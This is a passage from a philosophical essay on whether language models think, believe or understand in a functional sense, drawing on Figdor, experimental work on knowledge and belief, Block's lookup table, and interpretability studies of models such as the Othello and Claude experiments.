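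Polysemous senses also have to be established in the language. If Liu sees her friend John swinging on the monkey bars and says "John is a gibbon", she stretches "gibbon" to cover agile people, but the word does not acquire a second sense. The difference may be only a matter of degree, since a stretched use can become conventional if enough people repeat it. The use of "understands" for phones may well be partway to becoming conventional. If so, there may not yet be a definite answer as to whether "understands" has a weak sense.

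Liu lists "know" and "belief" among the philosophical terms that other authors have claimed are polysemous. These claims make version A worth taking seriously, but they don't establish it, because the two senses could differ in many ways, and version A requires them to differ in whether the subject knows what the relevant symbols mean.

She also cautions against drawing conclusions about the world from polysemy. The distinction between "fruit" and "vegetable" matters to cooks but does not correspond neatly to any division in nature. Likewise, a functional sense of "understands" would show how English speakers classify machines, but not that a machine which understands-f has a mental state. There may also be two kinds of state, as version B claims, even if English has no such sense.

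### Neurons that prefer and flies that decide

Biologists also use psychological words for things without language. They write that neurons prefer inputs of certain frequencies, that bacteria communicate and that fruit flies decide. The philosopher Carrie Figdor has examined at length how we should take such remarks, and a review of her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the four options she considers:

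- *Nonsense.* Applied to a neuron, "prefers" doesn't mean anything. The book attributes this view to Max Bennett and Peter Hacker.
- *Metaphor.* The word keeps its usual meaning, but scientists use it figuratively.
- *Technical sense.* Scientists use the word literally, but for something other than what it stands for in the human case.
- *One literal sense.* The word stands for the same capacity in neurons and in people.

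Figdor defends the last option, which she calls Literalism. Version A is closest to the technical option, but a technical sense of "prefers" would not apply to people in ordinary cases, whereas thinking-f is something people also do.

Figdor makes her main linguistic argument in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates* (2014). Only ballet dancers pirouette, so "the earth pirouetted around the sun" is a metaphor. But the earth and a dancer both *rotate*, in the same sense of "rotate". Figdor asks which of these verbs "prefer" resembles. WordNet, a large database of English words and their relations, lists four senses of "prefer". Only the two rare ones, favouring one person over another and giving priority to a creditor, are restricted to human social life. The two common ones are liking better and choosing. She finds a similar pattern in a standard classification of over 3,000 English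 verbs, where psychological verbs often share a class with verbs that apply to other things. She concludes that many psychological verbs, like "rotate", keep the same sense when applied to different kinds of things.

Figdor adds her own zeugma test. Joining "The child had a cookie in her backpack" and "the computer had a cookie on its hard drive" makes a pun, because "cookie" means a biscuit in the first and a piece of code in the second. Scientists write that four-month-old babies prefer watching displays that resemble human walking, and that a neuron prefers inputs of a certain frequency. Joining these doesn't make a pun, so she thinks we should take "prefers" to have one sense unless someone gives us a reason not to.

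Her data show, as she intended, that many psychological verbs carry no explicit restriction to humans. They are weaker evidence on whether these verbs have two senses, because a verb could require its subject to know what words mean without requiring it to be human, and a database of this kind might not record that requirement.

Figdor considers the technical option the strongest rival to her own view. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she distinguishes two forms of it. In the first, "decides" stands only for a pattern of behaviour when scientists apply it to fruit flies. In the second, it stands for an "exsanguinated", or weakened, version of what people do. In both cases, she asks for a reason to separate the human case from the fly's that doesn't simply assume the human case is the real one. We learned what vision is from our own case, but we don't conclude that the mantis shrimp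 has only a weakened version of it.

According to Figdor, in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Literalism implies only that the claim that neurons prefer things is literal and could be true or false, not that it is true. She limits the view to living things for now, for empirical reasons, and says that advances in artificial intelligence may lift the restriction. Someone who extended Literalism to a language model would still have to find out whether the model thinks, and could not answer a sceptic by saying that it thinks in some special sense.

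Figdor supports her view partly by eliminating the alternatives, but the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that she has missed one. When applied to another species, a word might stand for a related capacity that differs from the human one but is not a lesser version of it. Researchers who study animal behaviour commonly accept that cognitive capacities vary in this way. This option would suit a defender of the split who wants thinking-f to be a state in its own right rather than an inferior version of thinking-m.

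### What a shared model shows

Figdor also has a scientific argument, based on mathematical models that fit both humans and other creatures. One is the drift-diffusion model, which describes how someone chooses between two options. Evidence for each option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. The harder the options are to tell apart, the more slowly the evidence builds up. The model explains why people who have to answer quickly make more mistakes.

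In 2014 a team led by Shamik DasGupta applied the model to fruit flies. They trained the flies to choose the stronger of two concentrations of an odour, then made the concentrations more alike. As the model predicts, the flies then accumulated evidence more slowly and chose less accurately. Flies with a mutation in the *FoxP* gene took longer than normal flies to reach similar accuracy. Figdor takes the model's success in both species as strong evidence that flies and humans share a capacity for making decisions.

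Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, disagrees. Equations that describe the flow of liquids also describe the flow of cars on a motorway, because density and speed are related in similar ways, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. Psychologists built the drift-diffusion model on the assumption that people make decisions, so its success with people isn't how we know that they do. Its success with flies shows that flies resemble people in one respect, but we need a further argument to show that this respect is what makes something a decision.

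Drayson adds that there is also contrary evidence. Psychologists also model human decision-making as a series of steps in which someone identifies a goal, retrieves options from memory and picks a rule for choosing between them. Neuroscientists model it as activity in particular parts of the brain. Scientists have not successfully applied these models to fruit flies, which lack the relevant brain structures or reasoning skills. Figdor herself allows that even if the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, scientists could have good reasons to deny that the water makes decisions. Drayson thinks we may have similar reasons to deny that flies make decisions.

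Drayson's objection seems right, and it matters for the split because the functional sense also relies on similarity of role. The fact that one description fits both a person and a program does not by itself show that they share a mental state. We need to know whether the description captures what matters about thinking or only something thinking shares with many other things, as liquids and traffic both flow.

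Her other objection, however, counts against version A. Figdor holds that words such as "decide" used to be centred on humans and are now changing their meaning. Drayson finds little evidence that they ever were. Functionalists have long allowed that octopuses, Martians and even whole nations could be in the same psychological states as us. If flies turn out to make decisions, we may just have discovered more decision-makers. When zoologists discover a new mammal, "mammal" applies to one more species, but its meaning stays the same. So although Drayson rejects Literalism, she gives no support to the idea that psychological verbs acquire a second sense when we apply them to new things.

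### What people say about knowing and believing

The evidence so far has come from example sentences and databases. Experimental philosophers instead describe a case to large numbers of people and ask which words apply. Several have studied how knowing relates to believing. Most philosophers hold that you cannot know something without believing it. If ordinary speakers disagree, perhaps "know" or "believe" has more than one sense.

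*Belief through Thick and Thin* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, 2015) reviews the earlier experiments before reporting new ones. The debate began with *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2013), which used a story about a student called Kate. She has studied hard and memorised the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, but she panics in the exam, her mind goes blank, and she writes down "1603", thinking she is guessing. In one group, 87% said that Kate *knows* the queen died in 1603, but only 37% of a separate group said that she *believes* it.

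David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied that people may have taken "believes" to mean "is consciously accepting". When they asked whether Kate still believed it in the sense of holding the information in her mind, even if she couldn't access it, roughly 60% of people credited her with both knowledge and belief. The question itself spelled out what "believes" should mean, so the result shows that people can understand the word this way, but not that they ordinarily do.

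Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, ran four more studies, with stories about subjects including God, a cash register and a dog. The dog, a border collie called Cassie, barks four times when someone asks her what 2 + 2 is. Each participant answered whether Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 and whether she believes it. About 28% said that she knows it but does not believe it, and they made up 53% of those who said she knows it.

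Murray and colleagues' most striking result concerns Karen, a physics student whose parents taught her at home that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She still holds this view, but in her exam she answers "true" when asked whether the earth revolves around the sun. Nearly half of the participants, 46%, said that she knows that the earth revolves around the sun but does not believe it. The researchers explain this by saying that belief requires mental assent, or conviction, and that knowledge does not.

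Buckwalter and colleagues propose instead that people have two categories of belief. A *thin* belief only requires representing something as true and storing it as information. A *thick* belief adds something, such as liking the idea, openly endorsing it or acting to promote it. Every thick belief involves a thin one, but not the other way round. They suggest that knowledge requires only thin belief, and that Karen has a thin belief about the sun but no thick one.

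To test this, they divided 329 people into three groups. The first read the original story and answered the original questions. The second read a version meant to give Karen a thick belief, in which she later tells her friends that she cannot deny the evidence that the earth revolves around the sun. The third read the original story, but the question was whether "at least on some level" Karen *thinks* it, not whether she believes it. This wording was meant to bring out thin belief.

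In the original version, only 11% said that Karen believes it. This rose to 61% when she endorsed it to her friends, and 66% of those asked whether she thinks it on some level said that she does. The share who credited her with knowledge but not belief fell from 37% in the original group to 12% in the group asked about thinking on some level. The researchers had set 15% as their threshold for a negligible result, because about 10–20% of people in earlier studies said that someone knows something false.

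These are large effects, but they don't clearly show that "believe" has two senses. When Karen tells her friends that she cannot deny the evidence, she seems to have changed her mind, so we would expect more people to say that she believes it even if the word has only one sense. Buckwalter and colleagues accept this, and base their argument on the two changes taken together. But in the other change, they replaced "believe" with "think" and added "at least on some level". Perhaps "think" is a weaker word than "believe", or perhaps people will agree with almost any claim qualified by "at least on some level".

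Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2024), in *Evidence for distinct cognitive attitudes of belief in theory of mind*, also argue that people distinguish more than one attitude of belief. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* offers further evidence for thick and thin belief, and uses the distinction to argue that a long debate about whether moral judgments must motivate us rests on an ambiguity. Kripke warned about this kind of move, though this paper at least tries to find the ambiguity in what people say.

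Even if thick and thin belief are two senses of "believe", they are not the two senses that version A requires. Thin belief is quite close to thinking-f, since it consists in storing something as information. But thick belief adds endorsement or feeling, not knowledge of meaning. Karen understands the sentence "the earth revolves around the sun" equally well in every version of the story, and whether she believes it in the thick sense depends on her attitude to it.

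Cassie is a better test, because presumably she doesn't know what the sentence "2 + 2 = 4" means. If 28% of participants said that she knows but does not believe that 2 + 2 = 4, and these were 53% of those who said that she knows it, then about half of all participants said that a dog knows a fact of arithmetic. The story did encourage this answer by describing her as able to solve simple mathematical problems, but the question used the ordinary word "know", and nothing suggested a special sense. If the ordinary word can apply to an animal that has never learned what "four" means, a critic of Searle needs to show that a program can have the kind of state the word describes, and doesn't need a second, weaker sense of the word.

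## What a system must have to satisfy the functional sense

Critics of Searle have to explain what state a program would need, whether they appeal to a second sense of "think" or a second kind of mental state. For thinking-f, the state must play the role of a thought, but this tells us little until someone describes the role. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that switches on the heating by bending when the room gets cold. If that is enough to think-f that the room is cold, then Searle was right that a weak sense of "think" leaves nothing worth discussing.

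Philosophers have set different standards for the functional sense. The weakest concerns only how a system behaves. A stronger one also concerns how the system produces its behaviour, and the strongest requires internal states that represent the world and guide what the system does.

### Behaviour that we can interpret

Interpretivism is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that attributing them makes best sense of. When a woman looks out of the window, sighs and fetches her umbrella, we explain her behavior by saying she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. According to interpretivists such as Donald Davidson, she has the belief because such explanations make the best sense of how she behaves, and would behave, over a long period.

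Chalmers uses the interpretivist's definition of belief to define a new term, *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can interpret its behaviour, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes it is raining. He defines quasi-desires in the same way and calls the approach quasi-interpretivism. Because he is only stipulating what a word means, he leaves open whether language models have beliefs. A system can have both quasi-beliefs and real beliefs, as people do, since we can interpret their behaviour in the same way.

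The term "quasi-belief" is useful because it lets an engineer ask what a model quasi-believes without first settling whether it believes anything. For example, she may want to know whether a model quasi-believes the code it is writing is for Linux or Windows, since the two need different library calls. If the model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, she can predict that it will offer that solution.

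She also needs to know which system has the quasi-beliefs. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and may accept a claim in one and reject it in another. Chalmers argues that the quasi-agent we talk to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the model or the hardware.

But quasi-belief seems too easy to satisfy as an account of thinking-f. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what someone typed and turning the sentence into a question. If a person mentioned being unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we could say ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about the people it talked to. The difference between ELIZA and a language model does not feel to him like one of degree,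 and he thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are actual beliefs. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* similarly objects that interpretivism itself attributes mental states too freely to artificial systems.

Interpretivists can partly answer this objection. We can interpret ELIZA as curious only if we look at a short stretch of its behaviour. It would respond to nonsense containing the right keyword as readily as to a confession, and it makes almost no use of what people tell it. Over a longer stretch, its keyword rules explain its behaviour better than any desire does. But this answer depends on how much behaviour we look at and how varied it is, so it works only if enough of the right behaviour would guarantee that a system thinks.

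### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that behaviour alone cannot guarantee intelligence. Suppose a team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that a person and a machine could have in an hour. When someone types an opening remark, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person replies, it searches for one that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. The machine only matches strings of characters, yet its answers are as good as any the programmers could think of. Block concluded that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers.

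Nobody could build this machine. If the person had only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, a table for thirty-turn conversations would have to cover 10⁹⁰ of them, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The machine still counts against the claim that thinking consists in behaving the right way, because that claim is about any possible system. But behaviour can be good evidence of thinking in practice, since a real system that copes with long and unfamiliar conversations cannot have stored them all.

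A thought is a single state that affects many kinds of behaviour, and the table fails because it has no such state. Suppose we edit the table so that the machine answers "no" when someone asks whether it is raining. It will still say yes when someone asks whether to take an umbrella, because that answer is stored in a different entry. When a person stops believing that it is raining, many of her answers and actions change together. A functionalist can therefore agree with Block about the table and still disagree with Searle, who thinks no program would do any better.

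Some people think language models are not much better than the table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a "deflationary" view on which a model only matches statistical patterns in its training text. An older kind of program, the n-gram model, counts which words tend to follow a short sequence. After "The best pet is a", for example, it may find that "dog" is more common than "cat". On the deflationary view, a language model does the same thing on a vastly larger scale, and so is a real-world approximation of Block's machine. Good answers alone can't refute this view, which is one reason *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) emphasises looking inside the model.

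### Representations that guide behaviour

A more demanding standard comes from Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, who hold that a system with beliefs and desires must have both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They take five conditions on representation from different philosophical theories:

- *Information.* The system's states carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
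- *Causal power.* These states help to cause the system's behaviour.
- *Reasoning.* They affect its behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- *Structure.* The relations between the states mirror the relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
- *Selection.* The states came to carry this information through something like evolution or learning.

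The thermostat does well on this list. Its strip carries information about the temperature, controls the heating, and bends further as the room gets colder. Engineers also chose the strip because it responds to temperature, although this is not quite the same as evolution or learning. The thermostat most clearly lacks reasoning, because its state does not combine with any others. It cannot infer from "the room is cold" that "someone has left the window open". So a defender of thinking-f who wants to exclude thermostats should rely mainly on the reasoning condition.

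Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. Their main example is a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs, so a square can change colour many times. The model received only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no board or rules. It still produced legal moves almost every time, even when the researchers withheld from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games.

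The researchers used probes to find out how the model did this. A probe is a separate, usually small, program that learns to predict some fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. Their best probes could tell whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. This shows that the activations carry information about the board, but not that the model uses it. The activations might only preserve a record of the moves, from which the probe computes the position.

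Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activations. When they altered the model's representation of a disc from black to white, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Li compared the model to a crow outside the window that calls out legal moves and has the position laid out in seeds on its perch. If someone rearranges the seeds and the crow's calls change to match, it is hard to deny that the crow is using the seeds to keep track of the game.

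The experiment provides good evidence for the first two conditions and some for the third, since the model combines information about several squares to choose a legal move. But representing a board is not enough for belief, and Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident that models have the dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them, and they find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

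### When a representation counts as a belief

To believe that Paris is in France, a system must represent Paris and France and treat it as true that Paris is in France. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when a model has an internal state that marks sentences as true or false in the way that belief does. They propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

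*Accuracy* means that the state should be mostly correct on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. The reason is similar to Davidson's principle that we cannot begin to interpret someone without assuming that most of her beliefs about obvious matters are true, which he calls the principle of charity. If true beliefs did not help explain why a model performs well, there would be little point in attributing beliefs to it.

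But accuracy is not enough. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the test sentences included no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probes had detected some property that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth.

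*Coherence* means that the state should respect logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false and any paraphrase as true. Coherence should also extend to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. However, other properties, such as being true in some imaginary world, are coherent too, so this criterion is also insufficient by itself.

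*Uniformity* means that the same kind of state should mark truth in different domains, such as geography and arithmetic. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false sentences can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity.

*Use* means that the model should rely on the state when it works out what to output. For example, a user might ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the model represents as true that umbrellas keep people dry, it should recommend the umbrella. If researchers then push that representation towards falsehood, the model might recommend the newspaper, which gives some protection. This change would be evidence that the model was using the representation as a belief.

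The four criteria are not equally relevant to thinking-f, because Herrmann and Levinstein also want a state that researchers can find and measure. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. Accuracy is partly pragmatic too. A person whose teachers had lied to her about everything would still have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that reasonableness might be a better standard philosophically, though harder to test.

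Coherence and use seem more central. Block's table has no state that could be changed to alter a range of answers in a sensible way, so it fails the criterion of use. The thermostat fails the criterion of coherence because it cannot represent a combination such as "the room is cold and the window is open".

### Evidence from inside language models

Experiments have found many internal states that meet at least some of these conditions. Beckmann and Queloz divide the evidence into three tiers. A model has *conceptual* understanding if it connects different descriptions and appearances of the same thing. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding if it links concepts into facts and tracks changes, as the Othello model does. It has *principled* understanding if it finds a rule that unifies many facts.

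Their main example of conceptual understanding is a 2024 finding by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became strongest when a text or picture involved the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern responded to indirect descriptions and in several languages, so it was not tied to a particular phrase. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. This shows that the pattern affects what the model writes, but such an extreme change is weak evidence of what the pattern does in ordinary use.

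The evidence for principled understanding comes from a much smaller model. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained one to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. With 113 hours on the clock, 55 + 71 = 13. At first the model did well on the sums it had trained on but badly on new ones, as it would if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

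The researchers found that the model had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add two numbers by combining the rotations, which made the wrapping around automatic. At different points in training, they disabled the rotation mechanism and, in separate tests, everything else. The results showed that the mechanism had formed gradually alongside the memorised answers, which the model later lost. The researchers had encouraged this by penalising large internal weights, and the task was very narrow. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to maintain that training a network to predict can produce only a lookup table, because this network began with something like one and replaced it.

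Later work applies similar methods to larger models. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced the intermediate steps between prompts and answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in commercial use. Goldstein and Levinstein report that when writing poetry, the model activated possible rhymes before it wrote the line leading up to them. It also used many of the same internal features for a given concept in English, French and Chinese.

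In one of the Anthropic tests, Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". They had changed which state the model represented, not which city it should name, so the new answer is what we would expect if the model was working out the capital from the state.

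This result is close to what thinking-f requires, because the model's internal state for Texas combines with other information to produce an answer. But it does not show that the model thinks-f that Dallas is in Texas, because a belief should affect many answers and a single changed answer is evidence of only one step in reasoning. We would want the same change to affect other answers in the right way, such as which governor the people of Dallas elect or which countries their state borders.

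### Uneven performance

From research using the same methods, Beckmann and Queloz also conclude that a language model contains a "motley mix" of sophisticated and crude mechanisms, which work in parallel with little central control. For example, when the version of Claude that researchers examined adds 36 and 59, some mechanisms estimate that the total is around 92 while others work out the last digit, and together they produce the answer, 95. Even the Othello model relies partly on rules of thumb, and it seems to depend less on its representation of the board during the last few moves of a game.

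Researchers found that some models have a mechanism that correctly handles the logical form of a syllogism, but that cruder mechanisms, which respond to its content, can override it. The argument "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" is valid, provided that there are apples. So is "All apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits". But the models were less likely to accept the first because its premises are absurd. In a 2024 study that Goldstein and Levinstein mention, models that had learned a fact in the form "A is B" often failed when a question required the form "B is A".

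In 2025, Merullo and colleagues looked for this mixture throughout a model. They distinguished weights that matter for many different inputs from weights that matter only for a few. Removing the specialised weights suppressed the model's ability to recite text word for word and to answer factual questions from memory, but left its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage it was given largely intact.

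This bears on whether a model thinks-f that Paris is the capital of France, because its recall of the fact may depend on the same kind of weights as its recitation of a poem. But people also learn capitals by heart, and a memorised fact is a belief if the person or model can use it in reasoning. The Dallas experiment suggests that a model can do this with at least some of its stored facts.

Critics often treat uneven performance as a reason to deny that models have mental states at all. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) critically discusses this "robustness" strategy. One problem with it is that particular failures may not last. Beckmann and Queloz mention that models had trouble with ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Newer models, starting with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, have done much better on the first version of the test, though their scores don't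 show how they solve the puzzles.

Chalmers replies to the critics that we can interpret a model as having many quasi-beliefs as long as its behaviour has a core of consistency, even if it is too inconsistent in some domains to have any there. This seems right as far as it goes. A system can think some things and not others, so a failure with syllogisms about apples does not show that a model lacks a thought about Dallas. People also have blind spots and rely on mental shortcuts.

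The more serious problem is that we can infer less from a model's success than from a person's. If a person correctly answers a range of questions about Texas, we can be fairly sure that she is drawing on one body of knowledge, but a model might produce each answer by a different mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz make the related point, about trust, that people can notice that a shortcut has failed and look for a simpler principle that covers all the cases, whereas in a model the better mechanism may be outweighed by several worse ones. So a defender of thinking-f has to argue for each thought, or at least each domain, separately, and needs more evidence than correct answers.

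### What fixes the content of a functional state

If a model has a state that plays the role of a thought, something must still make it the thought that it is raining rather than some other thought. Searle used the example of a man shuffling symbols that could equally be Chinese, chess or stock market predictions to argue that a program cannot determine what its symbols are about. A defender of thinking-f also cannot say that the state is about rain because the system knows what the state means, since the functional sense is supposed to apply without such knowledge.

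That answer would not work for people either. If every state got its content from its owner's knowledge of what it meant, that knowledge would be another state with content, which would need further knowledge to give it content, and so on without end. Some states must therefore get their content in another way. Philosophers have mostly tried to explain that content by a state's causes, its role in the system, or the interpretation that makes best sense of the system as a whole.

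On a causal theory, a state is about what it reliably indicates. Fred Dretske, for example, held that a state carries the information that it is raining if, given certain background conditions, the probability of rain when the state occurs is 1. A simple causal theory makes error impossible, because a state that occurs only when it is raining can never be wrong about the rain. To solve this, Dretske proposed that the information a state carries during a period of learning fixes its content. After that period, the state can occur in dry weather and misrepresent it as rainy.

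Language models raise a further problem for causal theories. Rain affects a text-only model only through what people write about it, so the model's internal state is a better indicator of sentences about rain than of rain itself. Perhaps the state represents only that the text mentions rain. A defender can reply that a historian's beliefs about Julius Caesar also come from texts, yet are about Caesar and not the texts. But this comparison assumes that the model, like the historian, knows what the texts mean, and it may not. A causal theory therefore has to explain why the model's state is about rain and not about the words the model receives.

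Functional-role theories address this by adding a condition on what the state does. A state is about rain if it combines with other states, and affects behaviour, as a thought about rain should. According to two recent accounts that Beckmann and Queloz describe, a feature represents something only if it helps to cause the model's behaviour concerning that thing and the model's use of the feature explains why the model succeeds. On this view, the Othello model's states are about the board, not just the list of moves, because treating them as a record of the board explains why the model's moves are legal and why they change as they do when someone alters the states.

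This is a good reply to Searle's example, since we could not reinterpret the Othello model's states as stock market predictions and still explain its success. But role does not always single out one interpretation. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the rules and the starting position unchanged but swaps the squares C3 and F6. The model's state for C3 therefore has the same role in the original game that its state for F6 has in the rotated one. Only the names "C3" and "F6" in the input distinguish the two states, and nothing in the model connects either name with a particular place on a physical board. Our knowledge of the world is much less symmetrical than Othello, so this problem may be smaller for a model trained on ordinary text. Still, what a state represents seems to depend partly on causes outside the system, as well as on the state's role.

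A state's history may also help. On *teleosemantic* theories, a state represents what it has the function of representing, and it has that function because evolution or learning preserved it for doing so. This allows for error, since a state whose function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge misrepresents when it responds to something else. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that training selects a model's states in the way these theories require. One might object that training rewards a model only for predicting text, not for representing anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer a similar objection by pointing out that evolution rewards only reproductive success, yet it produced creatures that track the truth because doing so helped them survive and reproduce.

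On the interpretivist theory, a state's content is whatever the best interpretation of the whole system assigns to it, and no particular link between the state and the world fixes it. This avoids having to choose the right link in a causal chain, but two interpretations may be equally good, and then there may be no fact about which is correct. By itself, the theory would also imply that Block's table has beliefs, so it needs an added condition on how the system works.

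One could object that interpretivism makes content depend on us, as the meaning of a French sentence depends on French speakers. An interpretivist can answer that interpreters discover the content and do not create it. French speakers could change what a sentence means by using it differently, but no decision of ours could change which interpretation best explains what a model does. Searle would reply that the content is still only as-if, but that objection applies to the whole functional sense, not just to interpretivism.

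These theories are largely compatible, so a defender of thinking-f can draw on all of them. A state's role limits what it could be about, its causes and history connect it with particular things, and a good interpretation of the system is evidence that we have identified the state's content correctly. None of this requires the system to know what any word means. The causal part is the most open to objection, because a text-only model is connected with rain only through words that it may not understand in the meaning-requiring sense.

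## Understanding a word and knowing what it means

A dog can expect its dinner without having any word for dinner, but it sounds contradictory to say that someone understands the word "dinner" without knowing what it means. "Understand" is the hardest of the four verbs for a critic of Searle because, at least when applied to words and sentences, it seems to have only the sense that requires knowing the meaning.

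In his dissertation, *Understanding Language* (2001), the philosopher Dean Pettit explains the appeal of an idea he went on to reject, that understanding a word is knowing a fact about its meaning. Two claims seem true by definition. The first is that a speaker understands a word if and only if she knows what it means. The second is that if the word means M, she knows what it means if and only if she knows *that* it means M. Together they imply that to understand the German word "Hund" is to know that "Hund" means dog.

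A language model can write that "Hund" means dog, but a person who speaks neither German nor English could copy that sentence from a book, so writing it doesn't prove understanding. Whether the model understands "Hund" depends on what it takes to know that the word means dog, and on whether understanding a word consists in knowing what it means.

### Stated knowledge, tacit knowledge and ability

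People can know what a word means without being able to state its meaning. Most English speakers understand "soon" and "although" but would struggle to define either. Being able to state a meaning is also not enough for understanding. In *Language Understanding and Knowledge of Meaning*, Green (2010) imagines that a reliable source tells him that a certain sentence of Hopi, a language he doesn't speak, means that some alligators are bigger than most footballs. He can now state what the sentence means, but he doesn't understand it, because he can't see how its words combine to give that meaning. Something similar can happen in English. "No brain trauma is too minor to ignore" sounds like advice to take every injury seriously, but it means that we should ignore them all. A reader who can't see how the words give that meaning may have to accept it on someone else's authority.

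Speakers also understand sentences they have never encountered, so they must have some general grasp of how the meaning of a sentence depends on its words. In the 1970s the British philosopher Michael Dummett argued that a theory of meaning sets out this grasp as a system of propositions. Speakers know the propositions only implicitly, and this knowledge must show in how they use the language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes a widely accepted view that makes a stronger claim about the mind, namely that speakers have an internal representation of the rules of their language and use it whenever they talk or listen.

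Boucher and Gold (2002) quote an objection that Stephen Stich raised in 1971. Stich argued that only a few linguists have ever been aware of the facts of linguistic theory, and that some fluent speakers could never grasp them. He thought it odd to say that people know something they couldn't follow if a linguist told them.

"Knowledge of meaning" may cover two things. Gross (2010), in *Knowledge of Meaning, Conscious and Unconscious*, gives two grounds for ascribing it to speakers. First, we need to ascribe it to make sense of speech as rational action, as when a patient calls out "nurse" because he wants one and knows what the word means. Second, the best scientific explanation of linguistic behaviour may include it. To Gross, the knowledge ascribed on the first ground seems to differ from that ascribed on the second, both in its content and in what it does for the speaker.

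A language model could qualify as knowing what words mean on the scientific ground if researchers found the right structures inside it. Qualifying on the other ground would be harder, because the model would have to act for reasons. Waights Hickman, in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, ties linguistic competence to this more demanding kind of knowledge. In her view, speakers may not be able to state what they know about meanings, but they can draw on it when they reason about what to say.

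Others think understanding a language is more like being able to swim. Brogaard names Pettit and Brendan Balcerak Jackson as defenders of such a view in *The rational roles of experiences of utterance meanings*. The view draws partly on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Chen, Grimm and colleagues explain in *Machine understanding* (2026) that this idea suggests someone understands "bottle" when she can use it appropriately in different contexts, whatever representations she may have in her head.

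The ability account is the most favourable to machines. If human understanding is an ability to use words, the functional and meaning-requiring senses of "understand" may differ only in how much ability they involve.

### A meaning learned by luck

Pettit argued in 2002 that understanding does not require knowledge of a fact. His argument relies on the discovery that a true belief held for a good reason can fall short of knowledge. For example, a man who looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it happens to be right has a good reason for his true belief about the time, but he doesn't know the time, because he was only lucky. Philosophers call these Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used examples of this kind in 1963.

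Pettit constructs a Gettier case about a word. A traveller in Germany with fairly good German comes across the word "Krankenschwester" and asks an elderly man on a bench what it means. The man answers with authority, "It means nurse," which is correct. But he is senile, knows no English, and says the same thing to every tourist. The traveller's belief about the word is true only by luck, so he doesn't know what it means. Still, if someone tells him "Die Krankenschwester ist nett", he will correctly take her to be saying that the nurse is nice. Pettit concludes that he understands the word. On the usual reading of the argument, which McGlynn (2007) spells out, this kind of luck destroys knowledge but not understanding, so the two cannot be the same.

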